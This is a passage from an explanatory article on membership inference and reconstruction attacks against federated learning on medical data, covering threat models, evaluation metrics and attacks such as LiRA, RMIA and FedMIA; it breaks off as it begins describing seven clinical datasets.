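# Membership inference and GAN-based reconstruction attacks on federated learning with patient data

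## What does federated learning share, and who could exploit it?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on records that several organisations or devices keep to themselves. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes and sends out an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name at Google, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The method is useful in medicine because, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them.

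In federated learning, clients keep their patient records but share a model and the changes they make to it by training on those records. Someone who studies the model or these changes can sometimes infer information about the records. Membership inference means deciding whether a given person's record was used to train the model. Reconstruction means producing an approximation of all or part of a record. Some reconstruction attacks search for an input that would explain an observed change to the model (gradient inversion), and others train a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate the private data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) state in their survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, that the basic method carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

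### One training round

Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and it may have millions of them.

To train the network, a hospital needs a measure of how wrong it is. This is the loss. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$: about 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the right answer, and 2.3 when it gives the right answer only 10%. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

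$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\ell$ for the loss, $\nabla \ell$ for its gradient, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A round of federated training then goes like this:

1. The server sends the current weights, $w_t$, to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital computes gradients on batches of its own X-rays and adjusts its copy of the weights, perhaps going through its whole collection several times.
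3. Each hospital $k$ sends back its update, which in this version is its new set of weights, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server averages the updates and starts the next round with the result.

The average counts each hospital in proportion to its number of records. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ records, and the $K$ hospitals have $n$ between them, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

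The three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays, so their updates count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the average. If they return 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for one of the model's weights, the server sets that weight to 0.44. This procedure, called federated averaging, is still the most widely used way of combining updates, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

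How much an update reveals depends partly on how the hospital trains in step 2. In the simplest case, the hospital takes a single step on all its data. The server has the weights it sent out and the step size, so it can calculate the hospital's gradient exactly from the weights it gets back. Federated averaging normally involves many steps. A hospital that goes through 1,000 X-rays five times in batches of 50 takes 100 steps, and the server receives only the final weights.

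McMahan and colleagues knew from the start that updates could leak information, and they give an example in a footnote to their paper. If a language model has a separate input for each word in the dictionary, a word the user never typed contributes nothing to the gradient, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user did type. Similarly, if a simple medical model has one input per diagnosis code, a clinic's gradient would reveal which diagnoses occur among its patients. McMahan and colleagues expected the sum of many gradients from a dense image network to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". They also note that an update can never contain more information than the records it is computed from, and will usually contain much less.

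The finished model can also leak information, mainly through overfitting. A model overfits when it does better on the records it trained on than on new records from the same population, because it has learned quirks of those particular records as well as the general pattern. Some overfitting is normal, even with the standard precautions against it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took those precautions when training an image classifier and still found a gap of 8% between its accuracy on training images and on new ones. An attacker who sees an unusually low loss on somebody's record has some reason to think the model was trained on that record.

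### Hospitals and wearables

The three hospitals form a cross-silo federation, which consists of a few institutions that each hold many people's records. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) describes the typical medical case, in which hospitals have different patients but record the same clinical features, such as age, sex and medical conditions, so they can train a shared health model.

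In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones, watches or home sensors. For example, a model could learn to detect an irregular heartbeat from thousands of people's watches. Each client usually holds one person's data, so anything an attacker learns about that data is about that person.

The two settings also differ in how often a client is exposed. Avent and colleagues estimate that a cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients. They are nearly always available, the server can address each by name, and each may take part in every round. A cross-device federation may draw on up to ten billion devices, but only 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. A curious server can therefore collect a long series of updates from the same named hospital, while it may get only one update from each watch wearer,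 though that update rests on one person's data.

### Who could exploit it

Security researchers describe attackers by what they can see and what they can alter. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but studies what it receives, while a malicious one departs from the protocol to extract data. The table assumes a federation with no added protection and largely follows the threat models that Avent and colleagues set out. It adds an eavesdropper because *In the Pursuit of Privacy* (Topaloglu, Morrell and colleagues, 2021), a paper on federated learning in healthcare, raises the possibility that someone intercepts patient information on its way between institutions.

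| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update in every round, and every version of the shared model | Nothing |
| Malicious server | The same | The weights it sends out, the choice of clients for each round, and possibly the design of the model |
| Malicious client | The shared model in each round it joins, and its own records | Its own update, and through it the shared model |
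| Eavesdropper | Messages in transit; only their size and timing if the connection uses encryption | Nothing, as long as it only listens |
| User of the finished model | Predictions for any record it submits, and the weights too if it has a full copy of the model | Nothing in training; only its own queries |

The server is in the strongest position because it receives each hospital's update separately. A client sees other hospitals' updates only after the server has averaged them, but averaging hides little in a very small federation. With two hospitals, either one can recover the other's update by subtracting its own weighted contribution from the new shared model. To do this, it must know the relative sizes of the two datasets, which partners in a joint project probably do. With three hospitals, two would have to pool their knowledge to recover the third's update. This is one reason threat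 models such as the one in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), a proposal for a secure aggregation protocol, allow for clients that collude with one another and with the server.

An eavesdropper may also want to know which hospital sent an update. Topaloglu and colleagues suggest that all hospitals send their updates at the same time, to make it harder to tell which update came from which hospital.

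Users of the finished model have the least information to work with, but there may be many of them, and none needs to have taken part in the training. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited diagnostic models patient by patient and studied only this kind of attacker. They acknowledge that access to the weights or training updates poses a larger threat, but exclude it as unrealistic where an institution deploys its model carefully. That seems reasonable for a hospital that trains a model alone and offers only its predictions. It doesn't apply to a federation, where every client receives the weights and the server receives the updates unless something prevents it. They also note that federated training does not protect a model against attacks that begin after training ends.

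A federation needs to defend both the updates shared during training and the trained model, because protecting one does not necessarily protect the other. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a British government post from a joint series with the US standards agency NIST, calls protecting the updates "input privacy" and limiting what the trained model reveals "output privacy".

### What can leak

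News of a "leak" from a federated model could refer to any of four quite different things.

The narrowest thing an attacker can learn is membership, meaning that a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker normally has all or much of the record already, and how much this additional fact matters depends on who else was in the data. It may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population. Knolle and colleagues contrast this with a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer. An insurer or employer might hold someone's routine blood results without knowing of any diagnosis. If it could establish that those results were used to train the model, it would learn that the person has had cancer, without needing to recover any values from the record. NIST (2025),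 in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, gives a medical study of a rare disease as a similar case.

A group property is a fact about a set of records, such as the fraction of a hospital's patients who have a certain sensitive attribute. It may be unrelated to the model's purpose. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant in joint training could tell when a particular person first appeared in the others' photographs, although the model was only learning to classify faces by gender. A hospital might reveal commercially or politically sensitive information this way even if no patient could be singled out.

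A class representative is a generated example that is typical of one category in the training data. For the pneumonia model, it would be a plausible chest X-ray showing pneumonia, which may not match any particular patient's. NIST observes that attacks that generate class representatives produce images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly recover the training data. These attacks become much more serious when every record in a category comes from the same person, because the typical example then resembles that person.

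The last and most damaging kind of leak is an individual record, such as a patient's actual scan or the values in a row of a table. Accounts of the research sometimes claim this kind of leak too readily. CDEI, for instance, describes an early GAN attack as extracting training data and illustrates it with handwritten digits, but a convincing image of a 3 may show only what 3s typically look like, not a specific training image. To show that an attack has recovered a record, researchers have to match its output to a specific training example and show that it fits that example better than it fits others of the same class.

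### Differential privacy, secure aggregation and GANs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a computation releases. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

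Training procedures meet the limit by adding random noise. A smaller epsilon sets a stricter limit. The definition can also protect a whole patient or client instead of a single record, which matters when one patient contributes several scans.

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. This supports input privacy and removes much of the server's advantage shown in the table above, but the finished model reveals as much as it would without secure aggregation.

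A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced GANs, shows that in an idealised setting the generator eventually reproduces the distribution of the real data. This makes GANs interesting to someone who wants to imitate data they cannot see.

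### How researchers measure success

A membership attack typically gives each record a score, and the attacker labels every record that scores above some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of real members labeled as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members labeled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC (area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient but can mislead badly because it is an average.

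Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is identical, but the second is useless to an attacker, while the first does serious harm to the few people it identifies. Average accuracy can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. On the image classifier mentioned earlier, a simple attack that flags images with low loss as training data was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising images that had *not* been in the training data. When the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it found no members.

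They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. By 2025 this had become a common way to assess attacks, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). A hypothetical example shows why it suits medical data. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 residents of a city, 100 of whom were in a cancer cohort. An attack that identifies half the members but also flags 5% of non-members yields 50 correct matches among about 5,000 false ones. An attack that identifies only 5% of members but flags just 0.001% of non-members yields five correct matches and about one false one, so a person it flags was probably in the cohort.

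Researchers can also compute an AUC for a single record by training many models with and without it and comparing the scores. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset and found patients with near-perfect individual AUCs in datasets where the overall AUC was close to guessing. It's therefore worth checking what a reported AUC averages over.

Reconstruction needs other measures, since the question is how closely an image resembles the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel:

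$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value (255 in an ordinary greyscale image) and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The result is in decibels, and a higher value means the two images are closer. A typical error of 10 grey levels gives about 28 decibels, and an error of 50 gives about 14. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images. It is 1 when the images are identical and falls towards 0 as they share less structure.

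Neither score measures whether anyone could recognise the patient. Chest X-rays of different people all show ribs, a heart and dark lungs in roughly the same places, so a blurred average chest may score fairly well against almost any of them. The scores are more informative when researchers also report how well the reconstruction matches *other* patients' scans. A reconstruction could also have a high PSNR but miss a small nodule, which covers few pixels and may be what the patient would most want to keep private.

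## How can an attacker tell whether a patient's record was used?

An attacker who asks whether a patient's record was in the training data has to choose between two explanations for the model's behaviour. Suppose an insurer has a copy of somebody's chest X-ray, and the hospitals' pneumonia model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 94%. The model may have learned to recognise pneumonia from other people's X-rays. Or it may have trained on this very X-ray and partly memorised it. Statisticians treat such a choice as a test between two hypotheses, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) writes as

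$$H_0: x \notin D_{\text{train}} \quad \text{vs.} \quad H_1: x \in D_{\text{train}}$$

Here $x$ is the target record and $D_{\text{train}}$ is the training data, so $H_0$ means the record was not in the training data and $H_1$ means it was. Every attack in this section runs the target record through a model and turns the result into a score. The attacks differ mainly in how the attacker estimates the score to expect if the record was not in the training data.

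### Loss thresholds and reference models

The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off that is the same for every record. It needs only one query, but in the earlier example it found no members when the threshold allowed only 0.1% false positives. Carlini and colleagues explain that it fails because some records are harder than others. Any decent model will have a low loss on a textbook case of pneumonia, so a single cut-off flags that case whether or not the model trained on it. Training on an unusual scan may lower its loss a lot but still leave it fairly high, in which case the cut-off misses it.

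To do better, the attacker needs to know how models behave with and without a record. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, obtained this knowledge by training models of their own:

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the private training data and draws several training sets from them, holding some records back each time.
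2. On each set, the attacker trains a reference model (Shokri and colleagues called it a shadow model) that imitates the target model as closely as possible.
3. The attacker runs each reference model on the records it trained on and on the ones held back, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
4. A separate classifier learns to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs. There is one such classifier for each class, because a model's typical confidence varies from class to class.
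5. The attacker runs the target record through the target model and gives the output to the classifier.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on commercial services from Google and Amazon that trained models for customers without revealing what kind of model they used. They trained their reference models on the same service as the target, so they didn't need to know the type. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records each, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, where guessing would give 50%. The attack on Google's model was still 90% accurate when they trained the reference models on artificial records, which they made by starting from random values and keeping changes that made the target model more confident. The attack also worked on hospital discharge records, but less well.

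The classifier in step 4 still learns to recognize members across a whole class of records, so it can't adjust for one patient's unusual scan. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it identified only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for likelihood-ratio attack), uses reference models to study one record at a time. The attacker trains many of them on random samples of similar data, putting the target record into half of the samples and leaving it out of the rest. Each reference model then gives the record's correct label some probability $p$, which the attacker converts to

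$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This scale stretches out the differences between very confident predictions: 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. More importantly, the converted scores roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which raw probabilities and losses do not. The attacker can therefore describe the "in" scores by a mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and do the same for the "out" scores. If the target model gives the record a score of $s$, the likelihood ratio is

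$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the corresponding bell curve at $s$. A ratio above 1 favours membership. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other test based on this score can find more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are accurate.

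Suppose that, for the insurer's X-ray, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 3 if the record was in and 1 if it was out. The model's 94% confidence converts to a score of 2.8. Then

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(2.8-3)^2/2}}{e^{-(2.8-1)^2/2}} = e^{1.6} \approx 5$$

A model trained on the X-ray is about five times as likely to give this score as one that was not. For another patient, the same score could be slight evidence against membership. If that patient's X-ray were a textbook case, the mean scores might be 4.2 with the record and 4 without it, and a score of 2.8 would then give a ratio of about 0.8.

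The two curves also determine the record's AUC. With equal standard deviations $\sigma$ it is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the textbook case, the AUC is only 0.56.

### Why a ratio of five may mean little

How much an AUC of 0.92 or a ratio of five should worry a patient depends on how likely membership was before the attack. In the formal game that researchers use to define these attacks, a coin flip decides whether the target record is a member, so a ratio of five raises the probability of membership from 50% to 83%.

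A real attacker rarely starts with even odds. Suppose the insurer is checking a list of applicants and only 1% of them were in the training data. The odds of membership are then 1 to 99 before the test, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4.95 = 0.05$$

That is a probability of about 5%. For every member with a score of 2.8, there are about 20 non-members with the same score.

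In this example, membership is as likely as not when the score is about 4.3. About 10% of members score that high, compared with 0.05% of non-members. If scores for all the applicants' X-rays are distributed like the scores for this one, an insurer that flags only scores above 4.3 will miss about 90% of members, but about two-thirds of the people it flags will be members.

### How well LiRA works

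Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, while the loss threshold found none in either. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%. Part of LiRA's gain came from also running flipped and shifted copies of each image through the model, because the model had trained on such copies. Without them, LiRA found 5.6% of the members in CIFAR-10.

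The main drawback is the amount of computation required. These results took 256 reference models, each trained in about six minutes, but a large model of medical scans could take far longer. In the full version of the attack, the attacker also has to train new models for each new target. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose an offline version, in which the attacker trains only "out" models, in advance, and measures how unlikely a score as high as the target model's would be if the record were out. The insurer's score of 2.8 is 1.8 standard deviations above the "out" mean, and only 3.6% of "out" scores are that high. On CIFAR-10, the offline version found 7.1% of members, not much below the full attack.

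A hospital can get a rough idea of the danger without running an attack, by comparing the model's loss on new records with its loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between the ratio of these losses and LiRA's success. The gap in accuracy between training and new records seems to be a less reliable guide. Carlini and colleagues found models with identical accuracy gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as another. They also found that unusual training images, especially mislabeled ones, were much easier to detect than typical ones.

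### RMIA, a cheaper attack

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack that can work with a single reference model. They call it RMIA, for robust membership inference attack. It compares the target record, $x$, with many other records, $z$, from the general population:

$$\text{LR}(x, z) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta) \,/\, \Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta) \,/\, \Pr(z)}$$

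$\Pr(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the target model, $\theta$, gives to the correct label of $x$, and $\Pr(x)$ is the average probability that reference models give it. The top of the fraction measures how much better the target model does on $x$ than the reference models do on average. The bottom measures the same thing for somebody else's record, $z$. RMIA's score is the share of records $z$ for which the ratio is at least $\gamma$, which the attacker sets to 1 or slightly more.

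If the target model gives the patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 94% and the reference models average 73%, the top of the fraction is about 1.29. If 970 out of 1,000 other records have a lower value, the patient's score is 0.97 with $\gamma$ set to 1. An attacker who flags every record scoring at least 0.97 should wrongly flag about 3% of non-members. If none of the reference models was trained on the target record, their average is a little too low, and the offline version of RMIA scales it up to compensate.

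LiRA estimates a separate bell curve for each record, which is hard to do with only a few reference models. RMIA needs only an average for each record and gets the rest of its information from the population records, which take little compute to run through the models. With one reference model on CIFAR-100, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.87 for RMIA and 0.69 for offline LiRA. With 254 reference models, RMIA and the full version of LiRA both reached 0.91. RMIA's main advantage is that it comes close to that result with much less computation.

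Two details qualify this comparison. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used Carlini and colleagues' own code for offline LiRA but got much weaker results than the original paper reported, and other researchers have found the same discrepancy. More reference models also still help an attacker who wants very few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-100, offline RMIA found 2% of members with one reference model and 11% with 127.

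### What federation adds

All of these attacks work on a finished model however it was trained, so federated training alone does not stop them. In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) attacked a model that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10, using only the model's predictions. They made each image blockier in five steps, until little but its average colour remained, and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. It fell faster on images from the training data, presumably because the model had memorised their fine details. Without any reference models, the attack had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the loss threshold. But to find 80% of the members, it wrongly flagged 19% of non-members, far too many for an attacker looking for a few patients in a large population.

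The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes three advantages that participants in a federation have in telling whether a patient's record was used.

A server that receives each client's update separately can try to identify *which* client holds a record. If several hospitals train a model for diagnosing COVID-19, identifying the client reveals where a patient was treated, and so roughly where they live. An ordinary client sees only the average of the updates, so this would be much harder for it.

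The server and the clients also see many versions of the model. If a record fits one hospital's update slightly better than expected in a single round, that could easily be chance, but the same small discrepancy in a hundred rounds probably isn't. The hospital could still just have many similar patients, so the attacker needs to know what to expect from a similar hospital that doesn't hold the record.

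Finally, a participant can interfere with training. For example, a malicious server could add a component to the model that only the target record would activate, then check whether a client's training changed that component. Other forms of interference alter only the model's weights.

### The white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, were the first to use all three advantages. Their attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights as well as its predictions. With the weights, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss on the target record, which shows how the model would have to change to fit that record better. Training pushes this gradient towards zero for the records it uses, so a small gradient suggests that the model has already been fitted to the record.

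In the passive attack, the attacker follows the protocol and collects several versions of the model. For each version, the attacker computes each layer's gradient and output for the target record, along with the final prediction and the loss. A neural network combines these values from all the rounds into one membership score, which lets it learn from how they change over time.

In the active version, the attacker first makes the model worse on the target record by moving the weights in the direction that *increases* its loss:

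$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma \frac{\partial L^{x}}{\partial W}$$

$W$ stands for the weights, $L^x$ for the loss on the target record and $\gamma$ for the step size. The altered weights then reach the other clients as part of the shared model. If one of them holds the record, that client's training will quickly undo the damage and the gradient will fall sharply; otherwise, the gradient will change only gradually. A malicious server can also isolate a hospital by sending it a model that leaves out the other clients' contributions, which gives the hospital's own records more influence on the weights.

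Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-100 with a large image network, DenseNet. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Client, passive | 72.2% |
| Client, active | 76.7% |
| Server, passive | 79.2% |
| Server, active | 82.1% |
| Server, active and isolating the target client | 87.3% |

These figures were early evidence that even a client who sees only averaged updates can learn something about the others' records. They are limited as estimates of the risk to patients because they are average accuracies, which don't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives. The attack network also needs examples to learn from, and in the tests on finished CIFAR-100 models, Nasr and colleagues gave it 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, already labelled as members. An outsider would hardly ever know half of a hospital's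 training set, though a former partner of the hospital might know some of it. Nasr and colleagues also describe an unsupervised version, which needs a collection of records that overlaps with the training data, but not labels showing which of them were used in training.

Researchers also disagree about how much gradients contribute. On a finished DenseNet model, Nasr and colleagues' attack was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for an attack that used only predictions. But *CMI* (Zheng and Li) cites a proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues that an optimal attacker gains nothing from a model's gradients and internal values beyond what its outputs already reveal. *SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as applying to an optimal asymptotic setting, so an attacker with limited data may still benefit from gradients. The proof also concerns a single trained model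 and doesn't rule out an advantage for a server that compares many clients over many rounds.

Zheng and Li object, on more practical grounds, that some earlier attacks assume a malicious server can pick the same client in every round. If 10% of clients take part in each of 100 rounds, the chance that an honest server would pick the same client every time is $0.1^{100}$, so the client would soon become suspicious. They suggest about 16 rounds as the most that would look plausible. This objection matters for phones and watches but much less for hospitals, which may normally take part in every round.

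Zheng and Li's attack stays within that limit. The malicious server trains the model to give each target record its most likely wrong label, then sends the model to the chosen client. If the client holds a target record, its training corrects the model's label for that record, while most target records the client doesn't hold keep their wrong labels. Without defences, the attack could be right more than 90% of the time.

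### FedMIA: using the other clients as a comparison

LiRA needs reference models to estimate how a model behaves when a record is left out of training. A federation's server may already have a substitute, because it receives updates from other hospitals that probably don't hold the record. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, CVPR computer-vision conference, 2025) uses these updates in an attack by an honest-but-curious server, which has the target record with its correct label and sees every client's updates. The server takes three steps to test whether hospital A holds the record.

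**Measure how well each update fits the record.** The server computes the gradient of the shared model's loss on the target record, $g$, and compares its direction with the direction of each client's update, $I_k$:

$$M_k = \frac{\langle I_k, g \rangle}{\|I_k\|\,\|g\|}$$

An attacker can compute the cosine similarity between a hospital's update and the gradient of the patient's record. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the hospital trained on the record, its update should point slightly more towards the record's gradient.

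The server estimates the "record out" case from the similarities of all the hospitals except A. It first discards any hospital whose similarity is more than three standard deviations above the average, in case that hospital also holds the record. It then fits a bell curve to the remaining similarities, with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.

**Compare hospital A with the curve, and average over the rounds.** In round $t$, the server computes the share of the curve that lies below hospital A's similarity, and it then averages this share over all $T$ rounds:

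$$\tilde\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_A^t - \mu_{\text{out}}^t}{\sigma_{\text{out}}^t}\right)$$

If the average exceeds a threshold, the server concludes that hospital A holds the record. For example, suppose the other hospitals' similarities average 0.02 in one round, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and hospital A's similarity is 0.04. That is two standard deviations above the mean, which gives hospital A a score of 0.98 for that round. If hospital A didn't hold the record and its patients were like everyone else's, its scores would vary around 0.5.

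The method assumes that no two clients hold the same record. A patient whose scan is on file at two hospitals would break this assumption, and the rule for discarding outliers doesn't help in a small federation. With nine other hospitals, none can be more than about 2.8 standard deviations from their average, which is too close for the rule to discard any of them. The rule can only work with twelve or more clients.

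Zhu and colleagues mostly tested ten clients over 300 rounds, using CIFAR-100 and DermNet, a collection of skin-disease images. They trained two common image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | DermNet, AlexNet | DermNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
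| Gradient similarity alone | 7.3% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Similarity averaged over rounds | 54.7% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 19.9% |
| FedMIA with similarity | 67.0% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 31.8% |
| FedMIA with loss | 53.8% | 57.4% | 48.2% | 35.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over many rounds, and the comparison with other clients adds a good deal more. The last row uses each client's loss on the target record instead of gradient similarity. It found fewer members than the gradient version in three of the four tests, but still far more than the loss threshold or gradient similarity alone. A server that watches individual clients over many rounds can therefore find many members without using gradients. On DermNet with ResNet-18, both versions of FedMIA found about a third of the members with very few false positives, yet their AUCs were only 0.62 and 0.64, which on their own would have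 suggested that the model was fairly safe.

These results are for clients with similar data. When Zhu and colleagues gave the clients very different mixtures of classes, FedMIA's success on CIFAR-100 rose to about 99%, but they point out that this also makes the task easier. If a client's data contain only one class, an attacker can do well just by looking at a record's label. Similarly, if only one hospital in a federation treats a rare disease, anyone could guess where a record with that diagnosis came from. The 99% figure is therefore not good evidence that the model memorised individual records.

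FedMIA also became more effective with more clients, at least up to the 30 that Zhu and colleagues tried, and when each client trained on its data more times per round. It was much weaker against a federation that trained an image generator, where it found 3% to 4.5% of members. The attack needs individual clients' updates, so secure aggregation blocks it.

### What the attacker must already have

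All of these attacks require every part of the target record that the model takes as input. An insurer that knows only a patient's name and diagnosis has no X-ray to run through the pneumonia model. Nearly all the attacks also require the correct label, because they measure how well the model predicts it. The blurring attack doesn't need the label, because it tracks the model's confidence in its first prediction.

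Even with a patient's full record, an attacker can test only whether that record was in the training data. The hospital may have trained on a different scan of the same person. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki mention work by Suri and colleagues on testing for a person instead of a record when several organisations hold parts of that person's data.

The attacks differ more in what else they need:

| Attack | Access to the model | Other data or knowledge |
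|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Predictions | Some way to choose the threshold |
| Shokri and colleagues | Predictions | Similar records, real or artificial, and a way to train similar models |
| LiRA | Predictions | Similar records and, ideally, at least 64 reference models |
| RMIA | Predictions | Similar records and at least one reference model |
| Nasr and colleagues | Weights, preferably from many rounds | Some known members, a dataset that overlaps with the training data, or reference models |
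| Zheng and Li | One client's updates, and control of the model it receives | A small or medium-sized set of records to test |
| FedMIA | Every client's updates, preferably from many rounds | No further records |

An outsider's greatest obstacle may be getting similar records, since medical data are hard to obtain. This is easier for another hospital in the federation, which has patients of its own. Some attackers try to generate the records they lack with a GAN.

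The attacker's similar records don't have to overlap with the private ones. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the attacker's images and the training images were separate, as long as both came from the same source. With images from a different source, it found fewer members. Guessing the wrong network design weakened the attack only slightly, lowering the share of members found from 5% to 4% in one test. Using tables of data instead of images, Pêra and colleagues found that attacks did better when the attacker's models were a different type from the target. A hospital therefore can't expect much protection from keeping its model's design secret.

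## How often does membership inference succeed on medical and genetic data?

Success varies greatly between patients. When Knolle and colleagues audited medical models in 2026, their attacks did little better than guessing for most patients but were almost always right about a few. Success also depends on what the attacker can see. Knolle and colleagues attacked finished models, using only their predictions. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), invited the public to attack the separate models that four clients had trained on genetic data. In some tasks, participants could also attack the clients' gradients. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack by a server that sees every hospital's updates. This attack had the highest scores of all, but on very few patients.

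### Seven clinical datasets, patient by patient

Knolle and colleagues used seven collections of real clinical data.

| Collection | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | Type and stage of eye disease |
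| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Malignant, benign or not a growth |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Types of heart problem |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

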